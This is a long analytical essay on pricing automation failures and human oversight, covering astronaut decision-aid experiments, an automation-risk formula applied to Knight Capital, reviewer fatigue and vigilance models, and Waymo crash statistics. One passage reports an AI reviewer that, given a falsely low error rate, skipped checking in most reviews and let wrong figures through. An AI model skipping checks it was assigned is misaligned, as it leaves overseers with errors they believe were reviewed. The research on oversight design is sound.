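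By 2017, the tool's users were entering reliability by marking each type of failure as expected or unexpected. If that is the only input, a machine that fails once in 1,000 operations can receive the same penalty as one that fails once in a million. An analyst who wants to know whether the more reliable machine is worth its price has to supply both failure rates separately.

Adding penalties also assumes that the effect of one doesn't depend on the others. This seems wrong for reliability and alerts. Suppose an astronaut checks an unreliable system once a minute and a reliable one every five minutes. If failures occur at random moments and no alert sounds, she notices them after an average of 30 seconds with the unreliable system and 150 seconds with the reliable one. With a loud alarm, she might notice either failure in 7 seconds. Higher reliability therefore adds two minutes to her response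 time without an alarm and nothing with one, but an additive formula would add the same amount in both cases.

The experiment by Clegg and colleagues fits this account. A master alarm signaled every fault, and participants took their first diagnostic step after about 7 seconds on average. That time didn't differ significantly between trials where the decision aid worked and trials where it failed.

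Past failures can also change how operators respond to one type of failure but not another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults when it failed to sound, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Operators' experience of an unreliable alarm may therefore justify a smaller reliability penalty when the alarm fails again, but not when the diagnosis is wrong.

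### Missing advice and wrong advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) directly compared the two types of aid failure. Participants managed the cabin simulation through several trials on which the aid was always right. Then, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid. Both failures reduced diagnostic accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it much more. Missing advice mainly made people slower.

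Clegg and colleagues report figures for both failures in their time-of-day experiment.

| | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempted repairs that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the oxygen or nitrogen level spent out of range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between wrong and missing advice. Everyone received the wrong advice first, so they already knew that the aid could fail when the advice disappeared. In these trials, the cabin could also stay out of range for up to five minutes after the wrong advice, but only four after the advice disappeared. The 2015 comparison avoids the problem of order because each group experienced only one of the failures.

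This is awkward for a tool that models the automation penalty as added time. An astronaut who trusts a wrong diagnosis may order the wrong repair very quickly, but the cabin will stay out of range until she realizes her mistake, which a longer task time represents badly. The modeler can instead add the failed repair and the second diagnosis as separate tasks, with a probability that they occur. In the table, most of the attempted repairs after wrong advice were themselves wrong, so that probability could matter more than the penalty.

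### The tests

Sebok and colleagues beta-tested the tool at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Ten volunteers attended a three-hour training session, and two worked on each of five tasks, using a simpler scenario about fire detection. Eight returned results and a questionnaire. One found that very different fatigue conditions gave identical results. The developers traced this to two similar menus, one for creating a sleep history and one for selecting it, and moved them to separate tabs. They also added a help system and simplified the reports. The test made the tool easier to use but couldn't show whether its predictions were right.

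To predict recovery time, the developers ran an experiment close to the main scenario. Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues describe its design in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. The participants were engineering students and psychology graduate students, 54 of them according to the methods section and 56 according to the abstract. The setup combined a simulated robotic arm with a cabin simulation. One group steered the arm by hand along a guidance line, and the other supervised it on autopilot. In the cabin simulation, valves stuck or leaked and an aid explained how to repair them.

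The aid gave correct advice on six trials. On the seventh, its box appeared and showed that there was a fault, but gave no advice. Nobody had told the participants that this could happen.

The validation used four conditions, with the arm steered by hand or on autopilot and the advice present or missing. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for repairing it. Under the assumptions used for the arm simulation, every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally likely by chance with four points, so the two-sided p-value is 1 minus the correlation, or 0.01 for detection and 0.12 for repair. The detection result is hard to attribute to chance. The repair result is weaker, and an astronaut without advice would probably lose the most time during repair.

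A model can also do well on such a test without predicting much. Suppose repairs took 60 and 80 seconds with advice, depending on the arm's mode, and 120 and 150 seconds without it. A model that ignored the arm and predicted only that repairs take longer without advice would have a correlation of 0.93 with these times.

The experiment provides even less evidence about the penalty function. In both failure conditions, participants lost the same aid after the same six correct trials, and the same box announced the fault. The degree, reliability and missing-alert penalties should therefore have been the same in both. The results can show whether some total penalty is useful, but not whether its parts should be weighted equally or added together. They also can't be used to test the predictions for wrong advice or unannounced failures.

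### Changes after the data came in

The developers adjusted part of the model after seeing the data. Sebok and colleagues call the validation study an opportunity to make the model's predictions more accurate. It isn't clear whether the correlations of 0.99 and 0.88 describe the model before or after the adjustment. If they describe the adjusted model, they measure how well it fits results its developers had already seen.

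The task-switching model originally treated easy tasks as more attractive than hard ones. In the experiment, people spent more time on whichever task was harder, so Wickens and colleagues reversed the sign of difficulty in the model. They also dropped priority, which had little influence. Across eight conditions, the revised model's predictions correlated at 0.979 with the share of time people spent looking at the cabin display.

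Reversing the sign changed the model's predictions substantially. When calculated from the published ratings with the original sign and without priority, they correlate at only about 0.13 with the revised predictions. Because the revised predictions closely match the observations, the original ones could not have correlated with the observations at more than about 0.33. Some of the ratings were also estimates. Participants never rated the cabin task's difficulty separately for the trial without advice, so the researchers inferred it from workload in another experiment.

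Apart from the better fit, the reversal made sense because the preference for easy tasks applies when someone chooses among several waiting tasks, and here there was only one other task to switch to. An earlier meta-analysis had also found that people stay longer with a hard task once they have started it. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* reports a separate experiment with four tasks, which supported the conclusions that difficulty plays different roles in choosing a task and staying with it, and that priority has no influence. The revised model is therefore plausible, but it needs a test on new data before 0.979 can be treated as its predictive accuracy.

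The developers concede that a model with random variation and many outputs is virtually impossible to validate fully. They recommend designing an experiment around the outputs that matter most to users. For deciding how much to automate, the most important output is probably the share of recoveries that take too long, not the average recovery time.

### From delay to cost

S-PRINT's user chooses whether a run includes a failure, so the tool predicts a failure's effects but not its frequency. To calculate an expected cost, an analyst must supply that frequency, the cost of the lost time and the value of any reduction in workload.

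The length of the delay depends on which repair time it is measured against. In the invented example, an astronaut takes 50 seconds to repair a fault with an aid's advice, 90 seconds if she always diagnoses faults by hand, and 144 seconds if she unexpectedly loses an aid she relies on. Losing the aid adds 94 seconds to a repair made with its advice. But a designer deciding whether to install the aid should count only 54 of those seconds, because the astronaut would have needed 90 seconds if she had never had the aid.

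If every second counts equally, the aid is almost certainly worth having. It saves 40 seconds when it works and loses 54 when it fails, so it would have to fail on about 43% of faults before it stopped saving time overall. Failures that frequent would hardly be unexpected.

A deadline can change the answer. Suppose the cabin stays within safe limits for 150 seconds after a fault, and missing that deadline costs $200,000 because the crew has to abandon the arm operation and put on breathing equipment. The astronaut misses the deadline on 0.2% of faults when she always works by hand, on 40% when she unexpectedly loses the aid, and never when the aid works. Her time costs $10 a second, and the aid fails on one fault in 100.

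| Expected cost per fault | Always by hand | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Astronaut's time | $900 | $509 |
| Missed deadlines | $400 | $800 |
| Total | $1,300 | $1,309 |

The aid now costs about $9 more per fault than it saves. If it failed only once in 200 faults and nothing else changed, its total cost would drop to about $905 and it would clearly be worth installing. The result also depends on the cost of a minute. In the experiment, participants had to stop the arm whenever a cabin fault needed more than a glance, as NASA's safety procedures require. If a real astronaut has a colleague waiting at the end of the arm, each minute may cost twice as much. At that rate, $1,200 a minute, the aid would save about $380 per fault.

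Small errors in the predicted times can matter more than either of these. If recovery times after losing the aid follow a bell curve, and actual times are 10% longer than the model predicts, the share that miss the deadline rises from 40% to about 63%. The expected cost of missed deadlines with the aid rises from $800 to about $1,250 per fault. As with the arm simulation, a high correlation between predicted and actual times would not reveal the error.

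With the original figures, the decision depends on whether the relief from workload is worth more than $9 per fault. NASA's *Cognitive Workload* (2023) treats workload as perceived mental effort, which has no natural price. As with the robotic arm, the analyst could price the relief by the value of the other work the astronaut gets done, such as inspecting equipment. If the astronaut instead watches the cabin display and catches faults sooner, the simulation may already include that benefit in its shorter detection times.

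Reducing workload may also have no benefit, or even do harm, when an astronaut already has too little to do. S-PRINT's central scenario begins with such an astronaut, so an analyst who assigns the same value to every reduction in workload could credit automation for causing the boredom that makes the failure dangerous.

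## A 2026 formula for expected loss, applied to Knight Capital

S-PRINT leaves the frequency and price of failures to the analyst. A February 2026 preprint offers a formula that combines both with the chance that nobody stops a failure in time, though that chance is an input and not a prediction. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose it for AI systems that act on their own decisions, in fields from lending to medicine:

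expected loss per decision = failure probability × probability that a failure becomes harm × average severity of the harm.

In the notation of the robotic-arm comparison, this is *p* × *m* × *C*. Here, though, *m* depends on the level of automation, *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. If *m* is a known function of *A*, a designer can use calculus to find the cheapest level.

*A* is the largest of three scores. The first is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves the system's choice and 1 if the system decides alone. The other two rise as the system becomes harder to override and as failures take longer to detect. Srivastava and Sah use the largest because a single weak point can let a failure through. But a system that decides alone then scores 1 however quickly an operator can stop it. Their examples also don't follow the definition. A fully automated lending process gets 0.9 instead of 1,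 and one in which people must approve the larger loans gets 0.1, although human approval alone should put it at 0.5 or more.

The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure and that the level of automation doesn't change the probability of failure. Srivastava and Sah also show that *m* equals the probability that a wrong output takes effect, provided that the output then always causes harm. This condition excludes any recovery after the wrong action has begun, which is most of what the robotic-arm and spacecraft simulations predict.

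### The cheapest level of automation

Total cost per decision is the direct cost of running the system, plus the cost of human oversight, plus the expected loss. Call the first two *R*(*A*) and *O*(*A*). Both fall as automation increases, while the expected loss rises. At the cheapest level between 0 and 1, a tiny increase in *A* must save exactly as much as it adds, because otherwise a small move one way or the other would lower the total. Setting the derivative of total cost to zero gives the first-order condition:

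*R*′(*A*) + *O*′(*A*) + *p* × *C* × *m*′(*A*) = 0.

As an invented example, suppose running and oversight together cost $300 × (1 − *A*)² per decision and the expected loss is $600 × *A*². The condition becomes −600(1 − *A*) + 1,200*A* = 0, so the cheapest level of automation is one-third. The total cost at that level is $200 per decision, compared with $300 with no automation and $600 with full automation. If failures were twice as likely, the cheapest level would fall to one-fifth.

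The condition only finds a point where the total cost curve is flat, and a flat point can be a peak. To rule that out, Srivastava and Sah require all three cost curves to be convex, meaning their slopes never decrease as *A* rises. Any flat point is then a global minimum. They also say that the total is strictly convex, but their conditions don't guarantee this, because three straight lines whose slopes cancel would make every level cost the same. If at least one of the curves is strictly convex, there is only one best level. If the slope of the total never reaches zero, the best level is 0 or 1.

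Convexity may also fail in practice. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that nobody knows the shape of *m*, and they list an S-shaped curve among the possibilities. If harm rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again while each step of automation saves the same amount, the condition can hold at two levels of automation. Expected loss is at a local minimum at the lower level and a local maximum at the upper one, so a designer who solved the equation could end up choosing a level worse than those around it.

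*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar model in which the level of automation is easier to interpret. It is the share *a* of an AI agent's actions that no human reviews. An unreviewed action causes an expected harm *h*, which grows with *a* because errors build on earlier unreviewed errors. With a review cost of *c* per action, a form consistent with the published solution is

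expected cost per action = (1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + β*a*),

where β measures how strongly errors spread. The cheapest share is (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2β*h*) if that lies between 0 and 1. If *h* exceeds *c*, people should review everything.

With β at 1.5, which fits the published examples, an agent whose harm is 0.8 times the review cost should act alone on about 8% of actions. The share rises to 67% when harm is one-third of the review cost, and to 78% when it is 0.3 times. So if a review costs $10, raising the estimated harm from $3.00 to $3.33 lowers the optimal share by 11 percentage points. The model is conceptual and treats every reviewed action as safe.

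How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### The lending example

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with an invented lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The lender's AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs an average of $50,000 in fines, legal expenses and damaged reputation.

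| | High automation | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that become harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review prevents $1,050,000 of expected loss a month. If it costs $100,000, the lender gains $950,000. Review can cover its cost even without excellent reviewers, because each additional percentage point of failures stopped saves $15,000 a month. It would break even by raising the share of failures stopped from the automated process's 15% to about 22%.

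The 85% catch rate is still generous, because it applies to all failures, while people in the example review only approvals above $10,000. If one in ten failures fell outside their review and nothing else stopped them, reviewers would have to catch more than 94% of the rest to reach 85% overall.

The formula also has no term for false alarms, unlike Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule. The lender makes 970 sound decisions a month. If reviewers wrongly blocked 5% of them, losing $2,000 of profit each time, false alarms would add $97,000 a month and nearly double the cost of review. Review would still save the lender far more than it costs, but if failures were rarer, false alarms could make it cost more than it saves.

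### What happened at Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah's main case is the 2012 collapse of Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

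In late July 2012, a Knight technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed the firm's orders. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and it never retested the function. When trading opened on August 1, incoming orders activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

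Knight lost over $460 million, according to the SEC. Srivastava and Sah give the loss as $440 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits and raised no alarms. Technicians had detected the failure but not identified it when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the failure worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

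### The inferred failure probability

Srivastava and Sah put the case into their formula as

$440 million ≈ failure probability × 0.9 × $500 million,

and conclude that the failure probability was about 0.98 per deployment of new software.

The left side is the loss from one event, while the right side is an average over all deployments, including those where nothing goes wrong. By the same method, a family whose $300,000 house burned down could conclude that the fire had been certain. An analyst can't tell how often such losses occur from the size of one, and would need to know how many times Knight had deployed software and how many of those deployments had failed. The SEC describes one earlier mishap, in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. The SEC doesn't say how many deployments went without incident.

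The other two inputs are wrong as well. Srivastava and Sah use 0.9, the level of automation, as the probability that a failure becomes harm, although their lending example pairs the same level of automation with a harm probability of 0.85. They also use $500 million, their estimate of the maximum exposure, where the formula calls for average severity. Small corrections push the failure probability above 1, which is impossible. It is 1.02 with the $460 million loss that the SEC reports, and 1.04 with a $440 million loss and a harm probability of 0.85.

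Srivastava and Sah use the 0.98 harm probability to estimate what better oversight would have saved. In their first counterfactual, Knight adds human approval for abnormal orders and a switch that halts trading within five minutes, which they assume lowers the probability to 0.15. Suppose instead that one deployment in 500 fails this way (an invented rate) and their other inputs stay the same.

| Expected loss per deployment | Failure probability 0.98 | Failure probability 0.002 |
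|---|---|---|
| Knight's actual oversight | $441 million | $900,000 |
| Stronger oversight | $73.5 million | $150,000 |
| Saving | $367.5 million | $750,000 |

Stronger oversight cuts the loss by 83% in both columns because that percentage depends only on the drop from 0.9 to 0.15. Both numbers are assumptions, so the case provides no evidence for the 83%. The dollar saving is almost 500 times smaller in the second column. Srivastava and Sah suggest that oversight might cost $1 million to $5 million a year. It would be worth buying with twelve deployments a year, when it would save $9 million, but not with one.

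The second counterfactual assumes that better testing cuts the failure probability from 0.98 to 0.1, which gives an expected loss of $45 million. But if the true probability was 1 in 500, a probability of 0.1 would mean fifty times as many failures. The calculation therefore can't show whether Knight should have spent its money on testing or on oversight.

The case also fits the formula's categories badly. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Such a check is human oversight, but it would have reduced the probability of failure, which the formula treats as independent of oversight. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no automatic control to stop orders once the firm exceeded a preset limit. That control would have reduced the harm by adding automation.

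A five-minute halt would mostly have changed a third quantity, severity. The first wrong orders took effect immediately, so by the authors' own equation harm was already certain. If losses had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, stopping after five would have cost Knight about $51 million. (An average also gives no special weight to the risk of ruin, which was real for a firm that had nearly exhausted its capital.)

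Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. They call for data on more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, along with records of near misses and the number of deployments that produced the incidents. Until someone collects such data, *m*(*A*) has no measured values in any field, and designers can't use the first-order condition to decide how much to automate.

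### When failures become rarer

Srivastava and Sah say that an organization can reduce the failure probability or the harm probability independently. They discuss whether more automation might change how often the AI fails. But for a lender with human reviewers, whether the reviewers' catch rate changes as the AI improves matters at least as much.

Suppose a better AI fails on 0.3% of applications instead of 3%. If reviewers still miss 15% of failures, the expected loss per decision falls tenfold, from $225 to $22.50. If they become less watchful and miss 45%, it falls only to $67.50.

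The better AI reduces the loss in either case. Even if reviewers missed every failure, the loss would be $150, less than the original $225. Only the decision about whether to pay for the reviewers changes.

| Failure rate | Share reviewers miss | Monthly loss without review | Monthly loss with review | Net gain from $100,000 of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | $1,275,000 | $225,000 | $950,000 |
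| 0.3% | 15% | $127,500 | $22,500 | $5,000 |
| 0.3% | 45% | $127,500 | $67,500 | −$40,000 |

A lender that assumed a fixed catch rate would keep the reviewers for a gain of $5,000 a month and actually lose $40,000.

The 45% is invented, but there is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The miss rate rose as cancerous cells became rarer, averaging 51.1% when one image in ten was cancerous. Taking a majority vote among several students made this worse, because a vote amplifies the most common answer, and most students were wrong about the cancerous cells.

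Those students had no experience, knew how rare the cancerous cells were and got no feedback during the main trials, so the 51.1% isn't an estimate for loan officers. Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images. One image in five was cancerous, but some workers got feedback on a separate set in which half were. Those workers missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A lender could do something similar by mixing known bad applications into the reviewers' work. S-PRINT's reliability penalty represents the same dependence by adding recovery time.

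Pay is another reason the catch rate may fall. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), when pay depends on the accuracy of the final result, the necessary payments are inversely proportional to the AI's error rate.

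In an invented example, a lender pays a reviewer a bonus whenever the final decision on an application is right. A thorough check takes effort worth $5 to her and catches every error. If the AI fails 3% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 3 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $167 to make the effort worthwhile. If it fails 0.3% of the time, the bonus must be at least $1,667. The lender pays the bonus on nearly every application, because nearly every decision is right whether or not she checks. For 1,000 applications a month, the cost of motivating her therefore rises from about $167,000 to $1.67 million when the failure rate falls from 3% to 0.3%.

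### Reviewers who ration their time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a falling catch rate from a model of a reviewer who uses her time as well as possible. In the model, an AI's draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, she takes an average of κ minutes to find it, and her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long she has already looked. An error she finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one she misses leads to a loss of *c* minutes.

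Another minute of checking finds about 1/κ of the remaining errors, and each one found saves *c* − *R* minutes. She should stop when the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to κ ÷ (*c* − *R*), which doesn't depend on *q*. This share is 0.85% with Lijo's illustrative values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it escapes.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts with an escaped error |
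|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the share of errors she misses rises tenfold, so just as many escape. The only benefit is the time she saves, which averages 11.5 minutes of checking and about 0.9 minutes of repairing errors per draft. Under Srivastava and Sah's formula, which uses a fixed catch rate, the same change would reduce losses by 90% and save no review time. Lijo's version also has the advantage for a designer of measuring automation's benefit and its failures in the same unit, minutes of work.

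The constant escape rate depends on the reviewer knowing *q* and on that particular search pattern. Lijo also calculates the effect of trusting the AI too much. If the reviewer believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes of work on each draft, but the additional escaped errors leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial figures in AI-written briefs, where 30% of the drafts contained errors. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it checked the drafts and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment supports the prediction about overtrust for one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, but provides little evidence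 about human reviewers. It also couldn't confirm the constant escape rate, because the reviewer checked every figure whenever the stated error rate was 10% or more, and a full check caught every error.

### Reviewers who get tired

Better AI can also increase the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before. This calculation assumes that the extra load doesn't raise the error rate, which may be optimistic.

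*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. An AI coding agent proposes actions, and a filter decides which ones a person must approve. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers her catch rate by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. In a simulation with 125 actions and a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when she reviewed everything, and 42% got through when the filter sent her only the riskiest 64% of actions.

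In this model, the lowest level of automation isn't the safest. A designer who assumed that *m* always falls with more human review would send the reviewer too many actions. The result follows, as Turan acknowledges, from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to data from real people. The curve is steep, and after 65 reviews the reviewer misses four dangerous actions in five.

On the same curve, the invented lender's catch rate can fall sharply as workload grows. Suppose one reviewer handles 50 applications a day and starts fresh each morning. She misses about 13% of failures, close to the 15% in the lending example. If the volume doubles to 100 a day, she misses about 44%. With failures at 3% of applications, the expected monthly loss rises from $195,000 to about $1.33 million, nearly seven times as much. Hiring a second reviewer to take half the applications would reduce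 the loss to $390,000.

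## How average performance hides rare, costly failures

The hypothetical lender has 30 failures a month, so it can estimate its AI's failure rate fairly quickly. Most of the machines in the earlier examples fail far less often, and their average results can be misleading. A test may be too short to include any failures, while a laboratory experiment may include far more than ordinary work does. Even if failures occur as often in a test as in ordinary work, a success rate gives a small slip the same weight as a crash.

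### Tests that contain no failure

Suppose an autopilot fails once in 10,000 operations and an engineer watches 1,000 of them. She has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1,000). In most such tests, the autopilot from the opening example would appear to save its full $20 per operation, although it loses money at that failure rate.

A clean test still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

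(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 clean runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate. She needs 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ *n*.

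Good automation can easily fail such a test. An autopilot that fails on average once in 50,000 runs is five times better than the 1-in-10,000 standard, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

The runs also have to resemble the work the machine will do. A thousand runs along one path may show little more than the first. Years of ordinary trading at Knight Capital did not show how an old function would behave, because no order had activated it.

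An engineer can avoid part of the wait for failures by causing them on purpose, as researchers did when they gave the robotic arm wrong coordinates. This measures how well operators respond (*m*) but not how often failures occur (*p*).

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, calculates how much driving it would take to test the safety of driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

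Since no fleet is likely to be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also asked what it would take to measure a death rate after some deaths had occurred.

| What the test has to do | Miles | Years with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Measure a death rate of about 1.09 to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Show that a death rate 20% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | About 500 |

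The second row uses the 95% margin of error for a death rate estimated from a count of deaths. As a share of the estimate, that margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

The mileage in the third row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If their death rate were only 5% lower, the test would take 215 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. In an exact calculation with the same benchmark and confidence level, a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have about an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower within 580 million miles.

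Injuries and crashes happen often enough to be studied sooner than deaths. By the zero-failure formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety from fatal crashes through test-driving alone before putting them on sale. They recommended adding simulations, pilot programs and tests of particular scenarios.

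### What the driverless record shows

Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths.

At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to the newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one.

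At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. If the motorcyclist's death was the only one, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is still above the national rate. A fleet with the national death rate would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five.

The national average is also an imperfect benchmark, because Waymo's figures exclude freeways and come from a few cities without much snow. It is probably too strict in one respect. When two cars collide, a death rate for all traffic includes the miles driven by both, but the rate for a single company's fleet includes only the miles driven by its own cars. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles for traffic as a whole, but one in 100 miles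 for each driver.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three where 58 would be expected. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to just under nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo cannot classify some crashes until it receives the police report, so the count may rise.

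Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show that deaths fell by the same proportion. A fleet could avoid most crashes that injure people and still cause deaths through some unusual kind of failure. The record shows no sign of this, but three crashes are too few to rule it out.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo's driverless cars across a broader group of crashes. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this test per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The results varied from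 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, and federal reports for the study period, which ended in 2024, included no fatal ones. The 64 crashes are enough to show a lower overall crash rate. The absence of deaths is much less informative. With no deaths in 50 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3 ÷ 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national average.

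Both records also combine miles driven on different versions of the software. If an update introduced a rare fault, the hundreds of millions of miles driven before it would make the fleet's average look safe long afterward. The comparison includes only Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### Laboratory averages that count failures too often

In laboratory experiments, by contrast, averages can give failures too much weight. In the robotic-arm experiment by Li and colleagues, the coordinates were wrong on one of seven trials. Averaging all seven would give failures more than 1,400 times the weight they have in a system that fails once in 10,000 operations.

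Suppose a similar experiment produced the results in the first two rows of this table. All the figures are invented.

| | Guidance line | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Success with correct coordinates | 90% | 96% |
| Success with wrong coordinates | 80% | 40% |
| Laboratory average, with 1 trial in 7 wrong | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Reweighted average, with 1 operation in 10,000 wrong | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Expected cost per operation | $30 | $64 |

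The laboratory average slightly favors the guidance line. A designer can reweight the results by averaging the two success rates as for a decision aid, but using the failure rate from the field instead of the laboratory. This puts the autopilot ahead by 6 percentage points.

The last row uses assumed costs of $100 for an ordinary slip, such as a move the operator has to repeat, and $1 million for hitting the table after a failure. With these costs, the guidance line is now better by $34. The reweighted success rate doesn't reflect this because it counts both kinds of error equally. The autopilot has the higher success rate whenever the coordinates are wrong on fewer than 13% of operations, but it costs less only if they are wrong on fewer than about one in 67,000.

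Researchers can make all of these comparisons possible by reporting routine results and failure results separately, and by stating how many failures the failure results are based on. A designer can then apply her own failure rate and costs. Wickens plots routine and failure performance separately in his slides.

Reweighting corrects how much failures count but not how people responded to them. Wickens gives the example of a black swan failure that happens 0.1% of the time across a whole population but never to the typical user. A designer should use the population's 0.1% for *p*, but take *m* from people who have never seen a failure.

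Each participant can supply only one such observation. With 12 people, the 28-point margin of error on a 60% miss rate means that the autopilot's expected cost of failures could be from $32 to $88 per operation. Recruiting more people and exposing each to one failure would narrow that range, while hundreds of extra routine trials would hardly change it.

### Errors of very different severity

Evaluations of AI also often report a single success rate. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that OpenAI researchers built from real professional work in 44 occupations, such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts compared unlabeled work by an AI model and a professional, and the main score was how often they preferred the AI's.

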